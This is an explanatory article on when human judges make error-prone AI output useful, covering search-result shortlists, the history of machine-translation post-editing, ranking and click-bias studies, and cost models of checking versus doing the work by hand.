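# Putting a human judge after an AI system: when checking by people makes imperfect output useful

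## What does it mean to put a human judge after the machine?

Many AI systems are often wrong but still useful, because a person looks at the output and decides what to do with it. The web search engine is an old and familiar example. Suppose a washing machine stops with an error code, and its owner types the model and the code into a search engine. The search returns ten pages: four shops selling spare parts, three forum threads about other models, two videos about something else, and the page of the manufacturer's manual that explains the code. If each page counts as an answer, nine of the ten are wrong. That error rate would be unacceptable in a repairer, but the owner finds the manual within a minute and thinks the search went well.

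The search format is older than Google. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, told Kate Greene in *Q&A* (2007) that Excite and other early search engines already had a box to type in and returned ten results with a little information beside each. That information lets the person searching dismiss most of the pages without opening them.

The owner is the judge, the person who sees a system's output and decides whether to use it, reject it, correct it or choose among several outputs. Each page is a candidate, one output offered to the judge. In other settings, a candidate may be a diagnosis or a draft letter. The ten pages together are a shortlist, the few candidates that a system selects from many and shows to the judge.

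A judge can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is using an output that is wrong, as when the owner follows a forum thread about another model and orders a pump the machine did not need. A false rejection is discarding an output that is right, as when the owner skips the manual page because its title is only a part number. Avoiding both takes time, skill and attention. Checking a search result may take two seconds of reading, while checking advice about the wiring may take a call to an electrician. The nine useless pages do little damage as long as the owner passes over them, since that takes only a few glances.

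### Three forms of the arrangement

Search-engine users choose from a shortlist, and so do some recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes how recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job site, assess the people an algorithm recommends for a vacancy and add others from their own manual searches. A judge who can look outside the list is much less limited by what it omits.

Sometimes there is only one output, and the judge approves or rejects it. An email program suggests the end of a sentence in grey, and the writer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. A radiologist reads a program's diagnosis of a scan and agrees with it or overrides it. A judge who rejects the output has little to replace it with, because ruling out one diagnosis does not identify another.

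When a program drafts a reply for someone, that person corrects the draft. Translators do the same with the output of translation software and call it post-editing. A draft is usually part right and part wrong, so the judge has to find the faults and repair them, and may well fix nine sentences but miss an error in the tenth.

Chatbots combine all of these. They give a shortlist when asked for ten titles, a single answer to accept or reject when asked a factual question, and a draft when asked for a letter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that chatbot companies tell users that the system can make mistakes and recommend checking important information. This makes every user a judge, including those who have no way to check.

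All this is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase that covers too much to be precise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces it to aviation, where a user has to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises the action, and to machine learning, where people's responses feed further training. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) also describes the phrase as muddled, noting that computer scientists even use it for an annotator who labels the training examples a learning system is least certain about.

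Such an annotator is not a judge in the sense above. Google's paid raters, whom Norvig described to Greene, do similar work and make the difference easy to see. The company picked queries at random, hired contractors to say how good the results were, and tracked its search quality against their verdicts. None of the contractors needed the pages for anything. A contractor's mistake made a measurement slightly worse, whereas a searcher's mistake buys the wrong pump. (Google also tracked what searchers clicked on, so a judge's choice can end up as data as well.)

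Judges also differ from people who only watch a running system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's distinction between a person *in* the loop, who has to contribute before the process yields any output, and a person *on* the loop, who stands outside the process and can prevent, change or override its default output. A quick test is whether the work stops when the person leaves. Without the recruiter, nobody contacts the people on the list, but an industrial robot keeps working without its supervisor. One person can do both jobs, like the radiologist in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) who overrides single outputs and also reports patterns of error to the people responsible for the whole system.

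### Where the idea comes from

The practice of putting a human judge after a machine comes from translation. In 1951 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed the field in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*. He concluded that fully automatic translation would be inaccurate for the foreseeable future because a machine could not determine which sense of an ambiguous word the writer meant. Where accuracy was essential, he proposed "mixed" translation, with a person working before the machine, after it, or both.

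Bar-Hillel's arithmetic shows why an editor needs the machine to organise its output. Suppose a German sentence has 25 words and the dictionary gives two English equivalents for each. That makes 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible English sentences, too many for an editor to read. But if the machine first puts the words into English order and prints the alternatives in columns, the editor only has to make 25 choices between two words, and can settle most of them by glancing at a neighbouring column. Bar-Hillel reported from his own trials that this was rather easy, though the sample output he printed came from a hypothetical machine. He also imagined that a bilingual chemist, with helpers who each knew one language, might get through fifty Russian papers in the time the chemist would need for one alone.

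Human work before or after the machine already looked essential by the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, according to Hutchins (2001). But when Georgetown University's project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, it had to fall back on post-editing, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation, as Green, Heer and Manning (2015) report in *Natural Language Translation at the Intersection of AI and HCI*. The physicist Robert Beyer found that editing machine translations from Russian took him at least as long as translating from scratch, and he doubted that the result read as well.

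Martin Kay, a computational linguist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, thought full machine translation was an excellent research subject but had no chance of meeting the growing demand for translations. In *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation* (1980, reprinted 1997), he proposed a "translator's amanuensis", a word processor with a few simple aids for translators, to which developers would add more ambitious functions only as these became reliable. The aim, as quoted in Varga's *Humans versus (translation) technologies*, was to increase the translator's productivity "and not to supplant" the translator. According to Green and colleagues, Kay also argued that a machine used at specific points, under the translator's supervision, could flag its doubtful choices and would not compound its errors.

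Kay opposed bringing in the human judge only at the end. In *Machines and People in Translation* (1989), he warned that leaving professionals "clearing up after an incompetent machine day after day" would further shrink the already small number of translators.

Kenneth Church of AT&T Bell Laboratories and Eduard Hovy of the Information Sciences Institute shared his dislike of post-editing but shifted the question. They argued in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (1991) that whether a system looks good often depends on the use to which people put it, so that choosing the use well can do as much as improving the system. A good use, on their account, should meet as many as possible of six criteria:

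1. It sets reasonable expectations.
2. It makes economic sense.
3. Its intended users find it attractive.
4. It draws on the strengths of the machine and does not compete with those of the person.
5. Users can tell what the system can and cannot do.
6. It moves the field towards a sensible long-term goal.

Heavy post-editing failed most of these. Church and Hovy cite an evaluation of a system called Taum-Aviation, in which the translation step cost 7.9 cents by machine and 10 cents by a person. But human revision cost 6.8 cents for the machine's translation and 3 cents for the person's, and with preparation and proofreading the totals were 18.3 cents and 14.5 cents. In a Canadian government trial of another product, Weidner, human translation was nearly twice as fast when the evaluator counted every step, and none of the participants wanted to keep using the system.

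Unedited output did much better with a different group of readers. From 1963 to 1973, scientists at the Euratom research centre in Ispra and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory received raw machine translations. They judged 21 percent of the text unintelligible and needed almost twice as long to read it as original English. Yet 96 percent had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so, and 87 percent preferred it to human translation if the latter took three times as long. One reason they gave was that they could easily throw away a text nobody had worked on. Because the respondents were users of the service, the figures probably overstate its appeal, although one admitted rating it lower so that the developers would keep improving it.

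A trivial error best explains the gap. In the Canadian trial, the software put a French article before nearly every name in a very long list of crop varieties, though most should have had none. A reader looking for a variety skims past the articles and hardly notices them, but a translator has to delete each one and fix the capital letter after it, which makes checking the same output far more work.

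The verdict on post-editing is out of date. In an experiment presented in 2013, Green and colleagues found that post-editing saved expert translators time and improved the quality of their translations from English into Arabic, French and German. The researchers did not tell participants that the suggestions came from Google, and one participant remarked that they were far better than Google's. *Time Is Effort* (2025) cites other studies in which post-editing improved quality and productivity, and *CHORUS* (2026) applies the same arrangement to today's language models, with translators still overseeing quality. This work does not affect the six criteria, which concern the fit between a system and a use. Post-editing meets more of those criteria as the drafts get better.

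### Two claims to test

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, reached a similar view starting from a bad answer. In June 2024, after finishing an online application for an Indian visa, Evans asked ChatGPT about the process and got a list in which most points were partly or completely wrong. Evans observed in *Building AI products* that the same prompt and output could be a good or a bad result depending on why someone wanted it. Part of the problem was how the answer was displayed. Users can take ten links on a results page to mean "it's probably one of these", while a chatbot shows them one answer in nearly perfect prose.

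Evans's claim implies that searchers treat a list of results as a set of possibilities and become less wary when a single fluent answer replaces it. If most searchers simply click the top result, a list conveys less doubt than Evans supposes.

The other claim is a rule by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, which Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2025. Under this rule, error-prone AI helps if verifying its output is faster than doing the work yourself. Narayanan's example is searching for a product that meets a set of specifications, where confirming that one product fits may take far less time than finding it. He excludes uses where errors don't matter, such as asking for ideas.

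The rule compares two lengths of time and ignores whether the reviewer will notice errors, so a hasty check that misses every error would satisfy it. Critics also question how many tasks satisfy it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, accepts human review for narrow tools because the reviewer only has to decide whether an output makes sense in a wider context. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, so proper review requires the time and expertise that the tool was supposed to free. The paper calls the combination of full savings and full oversight incoherent. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, describes a similar problem in programming, where a system generates thousands of lines of code in minutes and people review them line by line.

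"Incoherent" seems too strong as a general verdict, because some analyses take as long to check as to do, but others take a fraction of the time. We can only find out which by measuring. Still, the objection shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who promises that human checking will both save time and guard against errors.

### Four conditions

The translators' experience and the two modern claims suggest four conditions under which a judge can turn poor output into something useful.

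A human judge can choose a good candidate only if the machine's output includes one. A store of 10,000 well-chosen words would cover more than 90 percent of an average German text, but Bar-Hillel rejected the common assumption that an intelligent editor could fill in the rest. He reasoned that the missing words are the rare ones, which carry the most information and are the hardest to guess.

The judge must also be able to recognise the good candidate. Bar-Hillel wanted post-editors who knew only the target language, since bilingual experts were scarce. Such an editor can tell that an English sentence is clumsy but cannot tell when a smooth one reverses the meaning of the Russian. Checking is much easier in "tip-of-the-tongue" search, where someone describes a thing whose name they have forgotten, gets a name back, and looks it up in an ordinary search engine. Aaron Tay notes in *Learning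 from Google Scholar* that even the linguist Emily Bender, a firm sceptic of language models, accepts that this use may be beneficial.

Checking has to take little effort compared with doing the work, and it has to be easy for the particular person doing the checking, as the list of crop varieties shows.

Finally, an error that the judge rejects must do no harm. A scientist at Oak Ridge who threw away a garbled paper lost a few minutes. But if a program pays an invoice before anyone checks it, the judge can only try to get the money back.

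## Why is a search engine useful when most of its results are not what the user wanted?

A search engine chooses from billions of pages but can fit only about ten on the screen. It scores the pages that might be relevant, sorts them by score, and shows a few lines about each of the top ones. The user then chooses among them.

### Scoring and sorting

The score estimates how likely a page is to be what the user wants. *Less is More* (Chen and Karger, 2006) uses a simple form of the calculation, which compares how common a page's words are in relevant pages and in irrelevant ones. Suppose one in a hundred of the pages about the owner's washing machine explains the error code, so the odds for any one page are 1 to 99. If the code appears on 90 percent of the pages that explain it but only 3 percent of the others, finding it on a page multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability to about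 23 percent. If the word "manual" is six times as common in relevant pages as in irrelevant ones, finding that too raises the probability to about 65 percent. Real engines combine many more clues, some from outside the page. The Cornell Daily Sun reported that Google counts a link from another site as a vote for the page. Engines also learn from users' clicks.

Researchers call sorting by this probability the probability ranking principle. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (IR is information retrieval, the study of search), showed that the principle holds under certain assumptions and fails without them. Suppose a page with a 20 percent chance of being right is directly above one with a 60 percent chance. Swapping them changes nothing for users who read both or neither, but a user who stops between them now sees the one more likely to be right. If the engine keeps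 swapping until no such pair remains, the pages are in order of probability. Wherever the user stops, no other order would have shown more right pages on average.

Gordon and Lenk (1992), in *When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?*, list three conditions for the principle to be optimal. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that 30 percent of the pages scored at 30 percent turn out to be right. The system must be certain of the probabilities, and the user must assess each page independently of the others. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze's textbook section *The 1/0 loss case* adds that nobody knows the probabilities correctly in practice, though the principle is still a useful foundation.

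A version of the principle that weighs the two kinds of error explains why a search engine should show so many pages that are probably wrong. *The PRP with retrieval costs* (2008), from the same textbook, sets one penalty, C₀, for showing a wrong page and another, C₁, for leaving out a right one. If a page is right with probability p, the expected penalty is C₀(1 − p) for showing it and C₁p for leaving it out, so the engine should show the page whenever p is greater than C₀/(C₀ + C₁). Suppose a wrong result takes the user two seconds to dismiss and a missing right one adds five minutes of searching. The threshold is then 2/302, or about 0.7 percent, so a page with a 1 percent chance of being right is worth showing. If the two penalties were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent.

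So a search engine's usefulness depends on whether people can judge each result quickly, and that depends on what the engine shows them. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) studied Google results in which each link came with the page's title, its address and a snippet, a short extract that changes with the query. For the washing machine, the snippet would show the sentence that contains the error code.

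A snippet seems to be a fair guide to the page behind it. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, had 25 students in Germany each rate 100 snippets and the 100 pages behind them, and found no significant difference between the average ratings. This evidence is limited, because overrated and underrated snippets can cancel out in an average. Joachims and colleagues instead compared results in pairs, and found that the preferences they inferred from students' clicks agreed with other people's judgments of the full pages only about three percentage points less often than with judgments of the snippets.

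### Measuring success by one good result

The usual measure of a list's accuracy is precision, the share of its results that are right. The washing machine search has a precision of 10 percent, but the machine's owner needed only one page. Researchers have other measures for searches where one right result is enough.

Success within the first k results is 1 if at least one of the top k is right and 0 otherwise. Its average over many queries is the share of searches with a right result in the top k. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first right result, so it is 1/4 when the first right result is fourth. Search length is the number of wrong results above the first right one. According to Chen and Karger, William Cooper introduced search length, arguing that users do not always want as many relevant documents as possible.

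These measures can disagree. Suppose one engine puts the right page first for one query and tenth for another, while a rival puts it second both times. Both engines succeed within ten results every time. The first engine has the higher mean reciprocal rank, 0.55 against 0.5, but its users pass 4.5 wrong results on average, while the rival's users pass one. Reciprocal rank suits searches where people rarely look past the top result, and search length those where they read down the list.

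### Reading down and stopping

In the cascade model, a user looks at the results in order and stops after taking the first one that seems good enough, or at the end of the list if none does. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested this by altering the order of results in a major search engine and recording how the clicks changed. The cascade model best explained clicks near the top of the list. The data did not fit the idea that some users click the top result whatever it is, or that attention simply fades from one rank to the next.

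The model of a user who reads down the list and stops at the result they click is a simplification. When Joachims and colleagues recorded students' eye movements, the students read from top to bottom on average, but about half the time they had also looked at the result just below the one they clicked. The model is still useful. Chapelle and colleagues (2009), in *Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance*, used it to build a measure in which a result's value depends on the results above it. A good page in third place is worth less if the first two results have already satisfied the user.

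Suppose that each of ten results has a 0.3 probability of being right, independently of the others. An engine that showed only one result would be right 30 percent of the time. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so the full list contains at least one right result about 97 percent of the time.

The user still has to pick it out. Take a careful user who accepts 90 percent of the right results they look at and 5 percent of the wrong ones. At each result, the chance of stopping at a right one is r = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance of stopping at a wrong one is w = 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Otherwise the user moves on, with probability 1 − r − w = 0.695. The chance of ending with a right result is therefore r at the first position, 0.695r at the second, 0.695²r at the third, and so on. For a list of n results, these add up to

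r/(r + w) × [1 − (1 − r − w)ⁿ].

With ten results, the careful user ends with a right result about 86 percent of the time, a wrong one 11 percent of the time, and nothing 3 percent of the time. A careless user, who accepts 30 percent of wrong results, has w = 0.21 and ends with a right result only about 56 percent of the time. In nearly all the other searches, the careless user accepts a wrong result.

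| Results on the list | List contains a right one | Careful user ends with a right one | Careless user ends with a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 66% | 59% | 48% |
| 5 | 83% | 74% | 54% |
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 56% |
| No limit | 100% | 89% | 56% |

As the list grows, the part of the formula in square brackets approaches 1, which leaves a ceiling of r/(r + w). The careless user gains almost nothing after the fifth result. The ceiling is also the probability that an accepted result is right, and it does not depend on the length of the list. More results therefore help a user who would otherwise leave with nothing, but they do not make the accepted result more trustworthy.

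A better engine raises the ceiling, and so does a user who is better at telling right results from wrong ones. The careful user is 18 times as likely to accept a right result as a wrong one, compared with 3 times for the careless user. Being pickier about right and wrong results alike does not raise the ceiling. Someone who accepts 45 percent of right results and 2.5 percent of wrong ones has the same ceiling as the careful user, but has to read further to get near it.

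The careful user looks at only about one more result than the careless user, 3.2 on average compared with 2.1, and this goes with a gain of 30 percentage points. The careful user may also need longer to check each result, since telling a right snippet from a wrong one can take some reading.

### Results that are wrong together

The calculation assumes that each result is right or wrong independently of the others, but real results tend to be wrong together. If the engine misreads the query, the mistake is likely to affect all ten results. In the extreme case, all ten are right with probability 0.3 and all ten are wrong otherwise. The list still contains three right results on average, but it contains at least one only 30 percent of the time, and the careful user's success rate falls from 86 percent to 30 percent.

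Robertson saw this weakness in the probability ranking principle, which considers each document without regard to the rest. Chen and Karger illustrate it with the query "Trojan horse", which can mean malicious software or the wooden horse of legend. Suppose 70 percent of users want the software and 30 percent the legend, and that every page is good on its own subject. Each software page then has a 0.7 probability of being right and each legend page 0.3, so an engine that sorts by probability lists ten pages about software. On average seven of the ten results are right, but 30 percent of users find nothing they want. If the engine replaces the last page with one about the legend, the average falls to 6.6, but every user finds at least one right result.

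Chen and Karger address this by choosing each result as if all the ones above it were wrong. The engine first lists the page most likely to be right, which is about software. If that page is wrong, the user probably did not mean software, so a page about the legend is the better choice for second place. Aiming to find one right page therefore produces varied results without a separate rule for variety. On standard test collections, this method found at least one relevant document significantly more often than sorting by probability.

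A shortlist needs candidates that fail for different reasons, because ten near-copies of one page give the user little more than a single result would.

### How well people choose from a list

The careful user in the example is hypothetical, but Joachims and colleagues studied real users at Cornell University, using a camera to record where they looked on the screen. They asked 34 students to answer ten questions with Google, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, and got usable eye data from 29. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often.

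That might only mean that the first result was usually better. So the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. One group saw Google's normal list, another saw it with the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list reversed. The researchers got usable eye-tracking data from 16 of the students. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything.

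Separate judges compared the snippets. Across the normal and swapped lists, there were 24 cases where the judges rated the second snippet better and the student clicked only one of the top two results. In 15 of them, the student clicked the first. When the judges rated the two snippets equal, students chose the first in 20 of 24 cases. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, meaning that users rely on the engine to have put the best result on top. It is one form of position bias, the tendency to look at and choose items near the top of a list, whatever their quality.

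Students still paid attention to quality. They chose the first snippet 34 times out of 36 when it was the better one, so when the second was better, its quality clearly led some of them to choose it. The numbers are small, and the judges disagreed on about one comparison in six.

The reversed lists showed what Joachims and colleagues call quality bias. Students read further, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03, but they also clicked on less relevant results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the average result clicked ranked 3.27 for relevance in the reversed lists, against 2.67 in the others (1 being the best on the page). In the example, this means the user becomes less strict as the engine gets worse. If the share of right results falls from 30 percent to 10, the careful user's ceiling drops from 89 percent to 67. If that user also starts to accept 10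 percent of wrong results instead of 5, the ceiling drops to 50 percent.

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reached a similar conclusion, but almost certainly from the same experiment, since the two papers share five authors and both describe 22 students, ten questions and three orderings. It adds that students who saw degraded lists examined them more closely and still succeeded less often. Students spent 10.9 seconds on a reversed list, 6.5 on a normal one and 5.8 on a swapped one, according to The Cornell Daily Sun. The extra four seconds on the reversed list suggest that they sensed a problem, though none reported one.

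*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, 2008) describes an independent experiment in Dublin. Thirty paid science students answered 16 questions about computing using an imitation of Google, which showed some lists of results in normal order and others in reverse. Google's top result received 70 percent of first clicks when it was listed first and 10 percent when it was listed last. The share for the result Google ranked tenth rose from 2 percent to 41 percent when it was moved to the top. The students could probably have recognised the better pages, because another 14 students, given the same results in shuffled order, ranked them much as Google did.

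Keane and colleagues doubt that trust is the whole explanation, because two of them had earlier found the same bias in plain text lists with no search engine involved. They think users may be satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best. In the cascade model, satisficing alone can produce a strong bias toward the top. Every result in the ten-result example is equally likely to be right, and the careful user has no faith in the engine, yet that user stops at the first result 30 percent of the time and at the tenth only 1 percent. The Cornell eye data are also consistent with satisficing, since students who clicked the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57 percent of the time.

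A decade later, users seemed more discerning. Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the Cornell design in 2016 with new questions. In the normal order, Google's first result got up to 80 percent of clicks. When the researchers moved it to second place, it still got about 55 percent. At the bottom, it got about 50 percent, five times its share in Dublin. In their statistical analysis, position had more influence than relevance on where students looked, but relevance had far more influence on what they clicked.

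The Hamburg results are not enough to conclude that people have become better judges. Most of the 25 participants were studying library and information management or a related subject, and may have taken courses on searching. They also had to use the results page they were given, whereas a student in Dublin who disliked a list could type another query. This restriction probably accounts for some of the clicks at the bottom. Finally, the participants rated the results themselves after finishing each task, which Schultheiß and colleagues consider an advantage over using outside judges. But someone who has just found the answer on a page knows that it was relevant, and that knowledge would strengthen the link between ratings and clicks.

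The experiments partly support Evans's claim about ten links. Most people take the top result when the engine works well, which is a sensible habit. They begin to treat the list as a set of possibilities when the top results look poor, but they do so imperfectly. Nearly all the participants were students, and they saw plain lists without advertisements, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people or to today's busier pages.

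### Errors that cost little and errors nobody notices

In these experiments, a user who clicks on a wrong result can still read the page and go back, so the click is not yet a false acceptance. This second check can make up for careless clicking. Suppose the careless user of the example, who clicks on 30 percent of wrong results, recognises five out of six of those pages as wrong after opening them, and keeps all the right ones. That user accepts only 5 percent of wrong results, and their success rate returns to 86 percent, though they waste a few page visits.

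Users can also reject the whole list and search again. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer account of the Cornell study, reports that the 34 students typed an average of 1.9 queries per question and clicked 0.9 results per query. At least one query in ten therefore led to no click. A new query takes a few seconds, and it can help even when all ten results share the same mistake, because the user can add a word that makes the intended meaning clear.

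None of this helps when the user passes over the right result. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, measured how often that happens by moving the best result to different positions on a page from Microsoft's search engine. They had usable data from 18 people aged 18 to 50. On questions of fact, when the best result was fourth, 89 percent of participants looked at it on their first visit to the page, but only 17 percent clicked it. When it was eighth, 22 percent looked at it and nobody clicked it.

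People may have missed the right result in eighth place because they stopped reading early, but most saw it in fourth place and still chose another. Guan and Cutrell attribute this to confidence in the engine's ranking. People did better when they were looking for a particular website, and 22 percent clicked the right result even in eighth place. A site's name and address are easy to recognise in a snippet, but a snippet may give little sign that the page contains a certain fact.

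Even the most careful reader cannot find a page that the engine leaves off the list. If the washing machine's manual exists online only as a scanned image, an engine that cannot read the image cannot match the error code to it. The owner then sees ten other pages, which look much like the results for a question nobody has answered. A page can also be hidden because others are more popular. Geri Gay, one of the Cornell researchers, told The Cornell Daily Sun that a popular site is not necessarily a credible one.

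A missing page does more harm when the user doesn't realise that something is missing. In the earlier extreme case, where the ten results are all right or all wrong together, careful users leave with nothing in 42 percent of searches and know that they have to try another query. In another 28 percent, they accept a wrong page and have no reason to search again.

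## When is checking cheaper than doing the work?

Someone who hands a task to a machine may have to spend time getting the output, checking it, redoing the work if the output is no good, and dealing with the damage from any error the check missed. The machine is worth using when these four things together take less time than doing the task by hand. Narayanan's rule counts only the time spent checking.

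Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. The machine's output takes 1 minute to get and 8 minutes to check, and it is right 70 percent of the time. Assume for now that the judge never misjudges an output and that work done by hand is always right. The judge spends 9 minutes every time, plus another 30 minutes redoing the task by hand in the 30 percent of cases where the output is wrong. The expected time is 1 + 8 + 0.3 × 30 = 18 minutes, 12 less than doing the task by hand. If checking takes 25 minutes instead of 8, the expected time rises to 35 minutes, and working by hand would be faster even though the output is just as accurate.

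In general, let h be the time the task takes by hand, g the time to get the output, c the time to check it, and p the probability that it is right. The expected time with the machine is g + c + (1 − p)h, which is less than h whenever p is greater than (g + c)/h. The machine has to be right more than 30 percent of the time with the 8-minute check, and more than 87 percent of the time with the 25-minute check.

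Real judges miss some errors. Let m be the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and L the cost of each such false acceptance, in minutes. The expected cost becomes

g + c + (1 − p)(1 − m)h + (1 − p)mL.

If the judge in the example misses a fifth of the errors, this comes to 16.2 + 0.06L. Using the machine still saves time overall, but only if each missed error loses less than about 230 minutes. The judge's working time falls from 18 minutes to 16.2 because a judge who misses errors redoes less work. A manager who measured only working time would therefore rate the worse judge as more productive.

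The judge could also skip the check and accept everything, at an expected cost of 1 + 0.3L. Which option is cheapest depends on how much harm an error does:

| Cost of a missed error | Cheapest option | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 63 minutes | Accept the output unchecked | 1 + 0.3L |
| About 63 to 230 minutes | Check the output | 16.2 + 0.06L |
| More than about 230 minutes | Do the task by hand | 30 |

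Two corrections to this estimate have opposite effects. A judge who also rejects one in ten of the right outputs adds 2.1 minutes of needless work. But people also make mistakes when working by hand. If 5 percent of handmade work is wrong and those errors do the same damage, the limit rises from 230 minutes to about 630. If 8 percent or more is wrong, using the machine is worthwhile however much damage an error does, because the machine and judge together then make no more errors than a person working alone.

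### Choosing how carefully to check

So far this section has treated checking time and the share of missed errors as separate numbers, but a longer check usually catches more errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to the AI and then chooses a checking effort s between 0 and 1. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. In the model's worked example, the share of errors caught is 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's skill at checking. Workers who catch an error redo the task, and may get it wrong themselves.

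The worker and the institution both gain from success and lose from failure, but the institution has more at stake and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort. Workers stop checking when more effort isn't worth it to them, which can be well before the institution would want them to stop.

In the example, the worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, and it also bears 30 percent of the worker's effort. If doing the task by hand takes 2 points of effort, the worker's payoff is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 2.5 for doing it and 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 for handing it to the AI unchecked.

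Checking isn't worth the effort for a worker who would catch only a sixth of the AI's errors even with full effort, so the success rate drops from 75 percent to 65, and the institution's payoff from 6.9 points to 4.9. A colleague who could catch two thirds of the errors with full effort chooses 72 percent of full effort and catches 59 percent. That raises the success rate to about 80 percent and the institution's payoff to 8.6, though the institution would still have preferred full effort.

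The model's main result is that AI raises a worker's value to the institution only if the worker's ability to check its output exceeds a threshold. Workers below the threshold either continue by hand, which changes nothing, or delegate to the AI and check its output too little. The switch is abrupt, so two workers of nearly equal ability can behave quite differently.

Better AI can make the results worse. Suppose a faster worker needs only 1 point of effort to do the task and cannot catch any AI errors. This worker gets 3.5 points from working by hand and 3.1 from handing the task over, so they work by hand and are right 75 percent of the time. If the AI's accuracy improves from 65 to 70 percent, handing the task over gives 3.8 points, so the worker switches to the AI and the success rate falls to 70 percent.

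The loss in the model arises because the workers' interests differ from the institution's, not because anyone is lazy or misled about how good the AI is. If their interests were identical, the extra option could never do harm. One remedy Huang and colleagues examine is to reward the checking itself where the institution can observe it, which widens the range of workers who check.

They also show how to fit the model to records of clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician got all 14 findings right in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's output, but took about a third less time with it. A difference of two cases is too small to show a real loss of accuracy. The example shows why the clinician and the hospital might disagree about whether the tool helps, though it was not meant as a test of the model.

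### The effort that remains

A better AI needs less correction, but a person still has to specify what they want. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of decisions, some of which are "novel", meaning that the AI cannot infer what the person wants. Human effort goes into specifying these decisions, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. In the model, a better AI lowers the effort per decision, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

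In Liang's simulations, a more capable AI reduces the effort people spend on checking and correcting, but not on specifying what they want. In one simulation, 30 percent of decisions are novel, and the AI is right on 95 percent of routine decisions and 30 percent of novel ones. If specifying a novel decision takes 1 unit of effort, the person spends an average of 0.84 units per decision: 0.30 on specifying, 0.05 on checking and 0.49 on correcting. With a much more capable AI that also catches most of its own errors, the total falls to 0.36, of which specifying still takes 0.30 and checking and correcting together take 0.06.

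Both simulations keep the share of novel decisions fixed, though a more capable AI could presumably infer more of what people want. Liang also concedes that the proportional growth follows almost directly from the assumptions. One assumption is that a person has to inspect at least some fraction of the output, which isn't true when a test suite or a machine-checked proof can check it instead.

Even when people have to inspect the work, a more accurate AI can let them do it much less often. Suppose someone wants an 80 percent chance that the work is free of errors between one check and the next. If the AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time, they have to check every 4 steps. At 99 percent, they have to check every 22 steps, and at 99.9 percent, every 223. The number of checks still grows with the length of the task, but a tenfold cut in the error rate lets the person check about a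 tenth as often.

### Correcting machine translations

Translation has the longest record of measurements. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised US government agencies on machine translation, published a small experiment on post-editing. According to the National Academies' *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation*, 23 translators each translated one passage of a Russian book on cybernetics and corrected a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks.

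Fast and slow translators had very different results, which the average obscures. The four fastest dropped from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, while the four slowest rose from 5.3 to 8.5. Some of this would happen by chance, because a translator who had a good day with the first passage would probably be slower on the second whatever the task. Another reason is that, for some translators, checking included nearly all the work of translating. Eight said they almost had to translate the original to correct the machine's version, and most of these were among the fastest.

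According to the National Academies' *Machine Translation at the Foreign Technology Division, U.S. Air Force Systems Command*, machine translation with post-editing cost a US Air Force translation unit about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, and post-editing made up only 31 percent of that. Outside contractors charged about $33 per 1,000 words for ordinary translation. In a test described in the National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, people reading post-edited physics texts were also 11 percent slower and 3 percent less accurate than people reading human translations.

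The committee found that computers worked much better in a more modest role, printing glossaries for translators. The German armed forces' translation agency had a machine print a glossary of each text's technical terms in order of appearance. In two small trials, translators without the glossary took 66 percent more time on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors, according to the National Academies' *Machine-Aided Translation at Mannheim and Luxembourg*. A translator can judge a suggested term much more easily than untangle a garbled sentence.

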